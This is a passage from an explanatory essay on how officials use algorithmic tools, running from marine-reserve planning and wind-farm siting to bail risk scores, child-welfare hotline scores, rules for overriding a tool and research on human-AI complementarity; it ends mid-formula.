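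An adviser on that second network also thought that Marxan couldn't properly represent the sustainable use of resources. Gibson and colleagues reply that it was designed for exactly this trade-off. One of them, Hugh Possingham, helped develop Marxan, so they may overstate what it can do. But they also found that the policy gave no clear weights to its two objectives, conservation and use, and no program could have set those weights for the officials.

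Two attempts to plan marine protected areas along California's coast had failed by 2004. A third succeeded, and in the last two of its four coastal regions, stakeholders themselves used a web map called MarineMap. About 60 interviews and an online survey suggest that the tool gave people a common language, helped them understand the scientific criteria, and showed them where their interests overlapped or conflicted.

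Using the map also made it harder to discuss things the map didn't show. A fisher can outline the ground she would lose, but it is harder for her to draw her worry that the trip to the next ground will be dangerous in winter. A chair can partly correct for this by setting aside time for discussion with the map switched off.

This evidence consists of participants' own accounts, and the survey had only 105 complete responses from a mailing list of about 3,000. The evidence can't show that the third attempt succeeded because of MarineMap. The interviews do suggest that participants' relationship with the software team may matter as much as the design, which fits the south-west Australian experience. People who trust the analysts are probably more willing to treat a map as a proposal.

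### A procedure for the county

The county board can adapt much of this for its wind farms. It should begin by using a draft plan to decide whom to invite. For each site, the analyst lists who lives nearby, uses the land or would pay, then contacts them directly, including those who don't belong to any association. The reef's staff went to more than 360 meetings in some 90 places during the second round, and accepted spoken submissions on request. If the board also wants to know what the county as a whole thinks, it needs to survey a random sample, because it can't learn this from submissions.

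The board then decides which terms are negotiable. On the reef, people could negotiate the location of a no-take zone but not the 20 per cent minimum. In the county, they can negotiate the split between sites but not the total of 100 MW. If a fixed requirement turns out to be wrong, the board should change it publicly and for everyone, not as a favour in one negotiation. The Authority promised to apply its principles only "as far as practicable". That wording is honest, but it could be used to excuse almost anything unless planners explain each exception.

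During the search, the analyst already notes who asked for each constraint. At this stage, the record should also include changes made by hand and requests that the board refused. In this example, the county starts from the cheapest plan, with 60 MW at A and 40 MW at B, and has a spending limit of 1,071 units.

| Request | Effect on the plan | Decision and reason | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near A: build nothing there | 50 units more | accepted: the board thinks a blocked site is more than 10% likely | whoever pays the 50 units, and C's neighbours |
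| Farmer at B: then move 10 MW from B to C | 5 units more, total 1,075 | refused: over the limit by 4 units | the farmer |
| Birdwatcher at C: then build 10 MW less at C | 110 units less, total 90 MW | refused: 100 MW is fixed | the birdwatcher |

The last column is there because the reason given for accepting a request often mentions only the people who made it. The second row may also embarrass the board, which found 50 units for the residents but refused the farmer another 5. The board may have a good reason, which the farmer is entitled to hear.

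The board should publish the record before it votes. The Authority's own report, with a long chapter on the basis for the zones, came out in November 2005, 16 months after the plan took effect. That was too late to change the plan, though people could still use the report to hold officials to account.

Some officials will resist putting their priorities in writing. Gibson and colleagues describe a tool for ranking projects to save threatened species. The Australian government chose not to use it. The government's official position is that every species must be protected, but it doesn't have enough money to carry out all the recovery plans, so it is already choosing between species. A published ranking would make that choice visible.

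Finally, named people have to answer for the result. On the reef, scientists advised on the minimums, staff drew the zones, the Authority adopted the plan and the minister put it before Parliament, so nobody could claim that Marxan had decided. It was less clear who was responsible for monitoring afterwards. The county should therefore name whoever will check the plan's effects, and should collect the first measurements before building starts.

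### Whose agreement makes a plan feasible

Consultation can favour people who are already organised. If it does, a "politically feasible" plan may just be one that the powerful will accept, and using an algorithm may make it look neutral.

The reef gives this objection some support. Fewer than 3 per cent of the neighbouring coast's 720,000 residents would have taken part even if every submission on the draft had come from a different resident. People from the conservation sector sent 37 per cent of submissions in the first round and 24 per cent in the second. Some of McIntosh's interviewees believed that the planners had listened more to recreational than to commercial fishers when each group asked to keep its preferred grounds open. Marginal electorates also helped determine how much compensation the government paid.

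On the other hand, the no-take share rose about sevenfold despite determined opposition. A 2006 government review recorded that recreational and commercial fishers thought the Authority was biased against them. If organised fishers could have dictated what was feasible, the plan would have been very different.

But fishers weren't the most powerful group. Tourism in the reef's catchment earned over A$4 billion a year, more than thirty times what commercial fishing produced, and tour operators can benefit from reefs full of fish. The plan followed the scientists' advice but also suited the larger industry, so the outcome alone can't show whether the advice or the industry's interests mattered more.

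Minimum targets give some protection against pressure. Because the 20 per cent minimum applied to each bioregion separately, planners couldn't meet it by closing only remote waters that nobody fished. But within a bioregion they could still choose the places that the best-connected people cared about least. A plan can therefore meet its targets while changing little in practice. One interviewee told McIntosh that two-thirds of the land added to the New South Wales forest reserves had never been suitable for logging.

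Powerful groups can lobby ministers privately, so dropping consultation wouldn't remove their influence. A better check is for an analyst who doesn't work for the planners to use the record of requests before the vote to count how many of each group's requests were granted and how much each group lost. If recreational fishers had their requests granted twice as often as commercial fishers, the planners have to justify the difference or revise the zones. The difference may be justified, for example if the recreational fishers' requests were easier to meet without missing a target. The count can't include people who never made a request, so the analyst should also compare the list of participants with the list of people the plan affects, and contact anyone missing while the plan can still change.

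## Supporting decisions made one case at a time

A county board chooses its wind farm plan once and can take months over it. Bail judges deciding whether to release defendants, and workers handling calls to a child-abuse hotline, make one decision after another and cannot hold a consultation for each. Instead, they get a prediction, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and often a recommendation.

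The objective can be incomplete here too, since the program predicts one outcome and the official may have to weigh several. But because these decisions are repeated, an analyst can check thousands of past cases to see whether officials did better or worse when they overrode the algorithm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on AI in criminal courts and compare the information available to the algorithm and the judge. The algorithm uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has these facts and also unrecorded ones, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Tiredness and the defendant's manner can also sway her. When she overrides the algorithm, she may therefore be acting on useful knowledge or on noise, and the decision alone doesn't show which.

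### When a sensible decision looks like a mistake

Suppose a judge sees two defendants. The first has a 20 per cent chance of missing court and looks after two small children alone. The second has a 15 per cent chance of missing court and no dependants. The judge releases the first and detains the second. This looks like a mistake if the decisions are judged only by missed court dates.

A judge releases a defendant who has a 20% chance of missing a court date and detains another who has a 15% chance. She may want to avoid the harm that detention does as well as missed dates. If a missed date does 100 units of harm, detaining the first defendant prevents an expected 20 units, and detaining the second prevents 15. If detention would do 30 units of harm in the first case and 10 in the second, she decided both cases correctly. An analyst who doesn't know about her second aim will report an error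 she didn't make. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem omitted-payoff bias in their 2018 study of bail.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" describes a program trained on past bail cases and simulates what would have happened if the program's risk ranking had decided whom to release. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same share of defendants in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Before blaming the judges' predictions for the difference, the researchers had to ask what else the judges might have wanted.

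The program did better than the judges in every category of crime, including violent crime, so the difference wasn't due to judges putting up with more minor crime to prevent violence. The program could also reduce racial disparities and still achieve its gains, so the difference wasn't due to judges trying to treat racial groups more equally either.

An analyst can also list the recorded characteristics that judges might care about for their own sake, such as the defendant's age, and compare defendants who are alike on all of them. If a judge keeps detaining the safer ones and releasing the riskier ones, concern for those characteristics doesn't explain it. But the list may be incomplete, and a judge who spared the children in the example would still look careless if nobody had recorded them. The county had the same problem with its Pareto front, where adding objectives helped only if one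 of them tracked the residents' opposition.

The law sometimes limits which aims a decision can serve. At a bail hearing, it may allow judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. At sentencing, judges may also pursue aims such as punishment and deterrence, so a score that predicts reoffending addresses only part of the decision. A designer should find out which aims the law allows before treating a judge's override as an error.

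### The case against discretion

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as recovery from illness or success in training. In the clinical method, an expert forms a judgement from the information, while in the statistical method a formula combines the information the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that decades of later research have found that statistical models predict better than experts.

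Meehl allowed an exception for cases where someone knows a decisive fact that is too rare for a formula to include. If a formula that is right most weeks predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

People see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100, someone who overrides it in two cases where it is wrong raises the total to 82. Someone who overrides it in 20 cases at random will, on average, turn 16 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones, which lowers the total to 68. Overrides improve accuracy only if they are right more than half the time.

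Studies of real overrides give reason to worry about how well people choose when to override. Firms whose hiring managers more often overrode a job test made worse hires. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, which may mean that experts know when a guideline doesn't fit.

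Critics of discretion also argue that a formula treats two people with the same recorded facts alike, whereas the outcome of a bail hearing can depend on which judge is sitting. They add that anyone can inspect and challenge the weights in a simple formula, but not the weights a judge applies in her head. Finally, an official can use omitted-payoff bias to excuse almost any bad prediction by saying afterwards that she was pursuing another objective.

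The algorithms themselves are far from perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the usual measure of accuracy ranges from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools. If one defendant goes on to misbehave and another doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score about 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A person who knows something useful has plenty of room to improve on that.

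### Judges who overrode the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Bail judges there receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of failing to appear and on the risk of a new arrest. The report recommends release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. It also includes details not used in the scores, such as a full description of the charges.

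A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than the designers did, rather than because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 (17.5 per cent) miss court or get into trouble again. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those (15 per cent) would have done the same, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

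The figure of 12 is hard to estimate because some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, where they had no chance to misbehave. The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see a misconduct rate of 13 per cent among those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see 14 per cent. Extending the line to a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants gives 15 per cent. Without a step like this, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

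The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This minority resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case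 in which someone on pretrial release had been accused of a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

These explanations are suggestive, as Angelova and colleagues say, but the main result is hard to dismiss as omitted-payoff bias. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A judge who spared parents of small children might still count as unskilled, but she would be pursuing an aim the law doesn't allow.

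Automating bail would remove the damage done by most judges but also the contribution of the best ones, so it doesn't follow that the city should do it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about oversight suits every official. They say courts should look for ways to teach the less skilled judges what the skilled ones know, or to constrain the less skilled judges if teaching fails.

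### Hotline workers who saw through wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The worker decides whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18, the program marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

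The county later discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for parts of a family's history, so the program had been showing some workers the wrong score. The county was open about the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to study what workers do when a score is wrong, since deliberately showing workers wrong scores would be unethical. They analysed 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

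The workers did use the scores. The share of cases they screened in stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the agency investigates as many as it can, but they chose different cases. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The hotline workers didn't always follow the scores, though. They screened in 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, which suggests the hotline workers had noticed real trouble. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

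These workers and the judges faced different problems. The errors in Allegheny came from wrong inputs, and a worker could find the right ones in the family's records. The judges mostly disagreed with a score that had the right inputs, so they needed to forecast better than a formula. The "true" score in Allegheny was also the algorithm's own output after correction. Workers who moved towards it showed that they could correct the algorithm's errors, but this doesn't show that they could predict better than the algorithm when its inputs were right.

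The workers' success also depended on seeing the raw records and having learned the job before the score existed. These conditions may not last, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later will read the records as skillfully. An agency could maintain this skill by having new staff decide some closed cases without a score during training.

### What to put on the official's screen

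A single recommendation is only one way to deliver a prediction. Each design in the table relies on the official knowing something different.

| Design | What the official gets | What the official must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | one proposed decision | recognise the rare case where it is wrong |
| Prediction set | all the answers the program finds plausible | choose among them better than the program could |
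| Highlighting | a few facts from the file | turn those facts into a judgement |
| Selective advice | a recommendation in some cases only | decide well alone in the others |
| Referral | only the cases the program passes on | do better than the program on those cases |

**Single recommendations.** A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations affected judges even though the predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a defendant she released commits a crime, she can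 point to the recommendation.

A recommendation also reflects a choice about aims, because someone had to decide how much risk justifies jail. If the law leaves that choice to the judge, the screen should show only the estimated risk. But a county that wants to jail fewer people may want the screen to show the recommendation too, because judges can point to it if they are criticized for releasing someone.

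Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, partly because judges often override them. They also point out that most tools in use are old statistical formulas, so this record is weak evidence of how judges would respond to newer AI.

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, which is a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hotline's program predicts whether an investigation will end in no services, services at home, or removal of the child. The analyst wants the set to contain the correct answer at least 80 per cent of the time.

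She takes nine past cases that the program didn't learn from. For each, she computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to what really happened. In order, the scores are

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85.

With n past cases and a target of 80 per cent, the cutoff is the score whose position is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.65. The program then lists every answer whose error score would be 0.65 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.35. If a new call gets 0.50 for no services, 0.40 for services at home and 0.10 for removal, the set contains the first two. If another gets 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set is empty, and the worker should decide without the program.

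The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it assumes that new cases resemble past ones, which is a serious problem for a hotline. The county knows how a case ended only if someone investigated it, and workers investigated the calls that worried them. The 80 per cent guarantee therefore applies to calls like those, but may not apply to the rest.

The guarantee also holds only on average across callers. If the sets are right 90 per cent of the time for a group that makes up three-quarters of callers, they could be right just 50 per cent of the time for everyone else and still be right 80 per cent of the time overall. An analyst can compute a separate cutoff for each group if there are enough past cases.

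Bail is a poor fit for this design. It has two possible outcomes, and a judge given a set containing both "will appear" and "won't appear" learns only that the program could not rule out either one. Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the official can rule some out from her own knowledge.

A hotline worker has access to hundreds of data items about a family and can't read them all during a call. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies programs that highlight a few facts for each case and leave the judgement to the person. The facts come straight from the file, so they are correct if the file is, and the person can check them.

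People can read such a selection in two ways. If the program shows only that a child has missed 20 days of school, a naive worker assumes that everything else in the file is about average for such a child. A sophisticated worker infers that the child probably has no arrests, because the program would have shown one. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones arbitrarily badly, and that finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can take an impractical amount of computation. They recommend designing for naive readers, which is much easier when the program can show only a few facts.

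Showing more facts doesn't always help. Suppose the child missed those 20 days because of a planned operation. Showing both the absences and the operation is best, but if there is room for only one fact, showing the absences is worse than showing nothing.

Guo and Spiess tried the idea on survey data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, with 44 characteristics each. Letting the program choose up to ten facts for each home cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, probably partly because the program had the price and could pick facts that pointed towards it. A hotline's program can't be given a child's outcome in advance. The readers in this exercise were also mathematical models, so the size of the gain for real workers is unknown.

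The program should give advice only where it helps, and it is safer for the program to decide when to do so, using past cases in which officials did better with advice than without, than for officials to ask for advice when they think they need it. Leaving the choice to officials favours those who need advice least. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports that the ability to tell when a model will be helpful is closely tied to the ability to forecast accurately.

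This approach needs a good record of decisions made both ways, which few agencies have. A worker who gets warnings on some calls may also take the absence of one as a sign that a call is safe, so the screen should show whether the program assessed the call and gave no warning or didn't assess it.

Under **referral**, a program handles some cases by itself and passes the rest to a person. The program that is most accurate on its own isn't always the best one for this. Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. Program P gets 90 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones right, for a total of 84. Program Q gets 95 per cent and 30 per cent right, for a total of 82. If a person who is right 80 per cent of the time takes the unusual cases, P and the person together get 88 right, while Q and the person get 92. Guo and Spiess cite a 2025 paper by Greenwood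 and colleagues that proves more generally that a program designed for delegation can be strictly better than the best stand-alone program.

They also cite Tan and colleagues, who in 2026 derived a rule for sending cases to a human reviewer when the reviewer's time is limited, and applied it to AI-assisted peer review. An agency with limited reviewer time shouldn't simply refer the cases where the program is least certain, because some of those are just as uncertain for a person. The reviewer's time would be better spent on cases where she can find something out.

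Referral also takes the most decision-making away from people. In bail, a program would jail or free some defendants without a judge. A county could use a milder version in which the program releases the safest defendants and a judge hears every case in which jail is possible.

### Rules for overriding

Whatever the design, an official needs to know when she may depart from the algorithm. A workable procedure starts by limiting the permitted reasons to three:

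- The score used a wrong or outdated fact, as in Allegheny.
- The official knows a relevant fact that the score doesn't use, such as a hospital appointment on the court date.
- The decision affects another aim that the law allows her to consider, and she names it.

The list doesn't include a feeling that the score is too low or giving more weight to something the score already counts. To apply the second reason, officials have to know what the score contains. Guo and Spiess cite Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who found that showing people which features an algorithm uses helps them combine its advice with their own information.

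The official then records the recommendation, her decision, her reason and the fact it is based on, as the county board did for requests to change its plan. The entry should take less than a minute, or busy staff will click the first option. She should write it before she learns how the case turned out.

Some agencies also require a supervisor's approval, but they should check which decisions this encourages. In Allegheny, a worker needs approval to screen out a high-scoring call but not to screen in a low-scoring one, which makes it easier to investigate unnecessarily than to miss a case that needs investigation. The county may well want this. In the bail study, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended overrides in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly all for detention, so requiring approval doesn't by itself ensure that overrides go in both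 directions.

**Feedback** is hard to arrange. Judges may learn from the newspaper that they released someone by mistake, but they never find out that they jailed someone by mistake, because a jailed defendant can't show that he would have behaved well if released. Without correction, judges learn to detain. Telling them about single dramatic cases would make this worse, given how the less skilled judges reacted to violent arrests unrelated to the case in front of them.

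It is better to show each judge the misconduct rate among the people she has released, alongside the algorithm's estimated rate if it released the same share of defendants. This comparison needs many cases. With misconduct at around 16 per cent, chance alone can easily move the rate by 4 points for a judge who has released 100 people. A gap of 2.4 points wouldn't stand out from chance until she had released about 900. An agency can learn something sooner by pooling several officials' overrides and grouping them by reason.

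The analyst should consider adding a fact to the model if overrides that cite it usually turn out well, and the fact should come off the list of permitted reasons if they turn out badly. For overrides that cite another aim, the test should be whether officials apply that aim to everyone, because an accuracy check would reproduce omitted-payoff bias.

Even if an algorithm treats two groups alike, people may override it more often for one group than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by Albright on Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more, which further widened the gap between Black and white defendants. In Allegheny, by contrast, the tool slightly narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom workers screened in.

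The same score can also push decisions in opposite directions for different groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read short accounts of defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. An average over all defendants would have hidden most of this effect. The effect may be different in real court cases.

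A reviewer should compare override rates for people with the same score. If officials detain 10 per cent of one group against the recommendation and 20 per cent of another, the recorded reasons may explain the gap. If officials cite the lack of a fixed address in most of the extra overrides, the reviewer can check whether released defendants without one miss court more often. If they don't, officials should stop using that reason.

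### When human oversight is only nominal

All these rules depend on officials looking at the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. Omission errors happen when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Commission errors happen when people act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

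A good average can hide the cases where a program makes people's decisions worse. The checklist paper describes a program for telling types of liver cancer apart that made pathologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People rely too much on a system when tasks are complex and time is short, and a judge with a long list of hearings faces both conditions.

Evidence from bail decisions gives little support for public scrutiny as a remedy for automation bias, although having to answer to others seems to reduce it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Voters may punish a judge for releasing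 the wrong defendant without ever hearing about defendants who were wrongly detained.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks inattention is only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. They can also legitimise a flawed algorithm, because an agency can answer every complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision. The blame for mistakes then falls on a front-line worker, even though her managers bought the system.

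Workers in Allegheny did catch errors, which partly answers Green. But they had access to the records and years of practice, and a policy can require a human decision without requiring either. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal. This would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. The delay seems reasonable for decisions about jail or the removal of a child, but probably excessive for sorting routine correspondence.

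European law is less demanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include some used in policing and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in policing and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

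Article 14 is about what people are able to do, and most of the bail judges were able to override. Before the rules apply, an agency that also wants to meet Green's standard could give its staff old cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many of the errors they catch.

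## Testing whether people and algorithm decide better together

Officials who catch deliberately wrong scores are paying attention, but their agency also needs to know whether this leads them to decide better. It has to measure how well people decide alone, how well the algorithm decides alone, and how well people decide with the algorithm's help, using comparable cases for all three.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as

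L(together) < min{L(people), L(algorithm)},

where L is the average error on the same set of cases. Augmentation is a weaker result that requires only L(together) < L(people). An algorithm can therefore help people while the people make the algorithm's decisions worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same set-up for two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Both tasks showed augmentation, because people did better with the AI than without it, but only the bird task showed complementarity, where the two together do better than either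 alone.

Testing for augmentation, meaning whether people decide better with the algorithm than without it, is reasonable where the law requires a person to decide, since the algorithm can't be used alone. But a positive result doesn't support the usual argument for letting officials override the algorithm, which is that their judgement adds something.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three results, and found 106 in 74 papers. They compared the experiments using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

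In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They report the October 2026 results of the new review, which AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes (measured differences) | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
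| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews people did better with AI help, but on average an agency would have done better still by using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the newer experiments didn't test the AI alone. The AI agents may also have missed studies or misread numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Still, the two reviews reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

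Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI's advice.

The results also depended on the kind of task. The combination did worse than the better of the two when people decided among a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain for creating is estimated from 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. A board that picks one of four wind farm plans is deciding in this sense, while the planners who redrew the Great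 Barrier Reef's zones by hand were doing something closer to creating.

In most of the experiments on decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made it again. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. That is mildly encouraging for designs in which the algorithm checks feasibility and people judge acceptability, but the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways that explain the better results.

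The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies in the 2024 review. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants found out which answers were right in only ten studies.

This may explain why the 2024 review found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. When people got explanations but didn't learn the outcomes, Berger and colleagues found that people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from 24 effect sizes and its range of uncertainty included zero. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.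 If feedback is the reason, complementarity will be hard to achieve in bail decisions, because judges never learn how the people they jailed would have behaved.

### The value of advice and the loss from misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that, for squared error and related measures, the reduction in a person's error from using an AI equals

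value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it.

The first term is how much the error would fall if the person perfectly combined the AI's advice with her own knowledge. The second is the average gap between that ideal decision and the one she makes. If the second term is larger, she would decide better without the AI, even if its advice is informative.

One common way to misuse advice is to count the same evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. A doctor who sees a fracture on an X-ray may feel doubly sure when an AI also detects it, although the AI analyzed the same X-ray.

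The formulas of Amin and colleagues show when it matters that a person mistakes facts she already knows for new ones. Suppose someone is estimating a number. With no information, her average squared error would be 100, but she knows 40 equally useful facts, which cut it to 50. An AI then gives her its own estimate. She already knows 70 per cent of the facts behind that estimate but treats all of them as new.

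| Facts the AI uses | Of these, already known to her | Error, AI alone | Error, ideal use of both | Error, her actual use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| 40 | 28 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| 50 | 35 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 47.3 |

In the first row, the AI's new information could lower the figure by 1.4, from 50 to 48.6. Misusing it adds 2.6, so she does 1.2 worse with the AI than without it. The second row shows complementarity, because together they reach 48.9, which is lower than either manages alone. In the third, the AI still helps her, but it would do better without her.

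With these numbers, complementarity exists only when the AI uses between about 32 and 42 facts. Even a weak AI would help her if she knew less than half of what it uses, but if she knew more than three-quarters of it, the two together would never do best.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do better than people using AI, if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same flawed way. The second condition is doubtful, because people can learn. In the table, ideal use of both the person and the AI beats the AI alone in every row, though by only 0.7 in the last. The result also assumes that the person and the AI estimate the same number and that only the error in that number matters. A board member who knows that the residents near site A would sue has information the cost model lacks. That information will improve the measured result only if the measure includes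 whether the turbines get built.

### Errors that people and algorithms share

Two weak sources of evidence can be strong together if their errors are independent. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and each give a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. When only one of them is consulted, an alarm means a 6.5 per cent chance that the patient is ill. When both are consulted and both raise an alarm, the chance is 83.1 per cent. If the AI had instead learned to copy the doctor, its alarm would add no information and the chance would stay at 6.5 per cent.

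The same holds for estimates. Suppose a person and an algorithm each have an average squared error of 100, and the person averages their two estimates. The error of that average is 50 × (1 + r), where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 50 if the errors are unrelated, 95 if r is 0.9, and 25 if r is −0.5, which means one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

This assumes that she knows how good the algorithm is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study someone who doesn't. She can easily get the AI's forecasts and compare them with her own, but finding out what really happened is slow or expensive. They ask when she can be certain of doing better with the AI than alone.

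If the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, she needs only to be sure that the AI's forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. She can then adjust her forecast slightly towards whatever the AI adds, and her error falls however good the AI turns out to be. If the errors are positively correlated, there is a limit. Put the truth on a scale where its variance is 1. Their condition then amounts to

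c < m × (1 − R),

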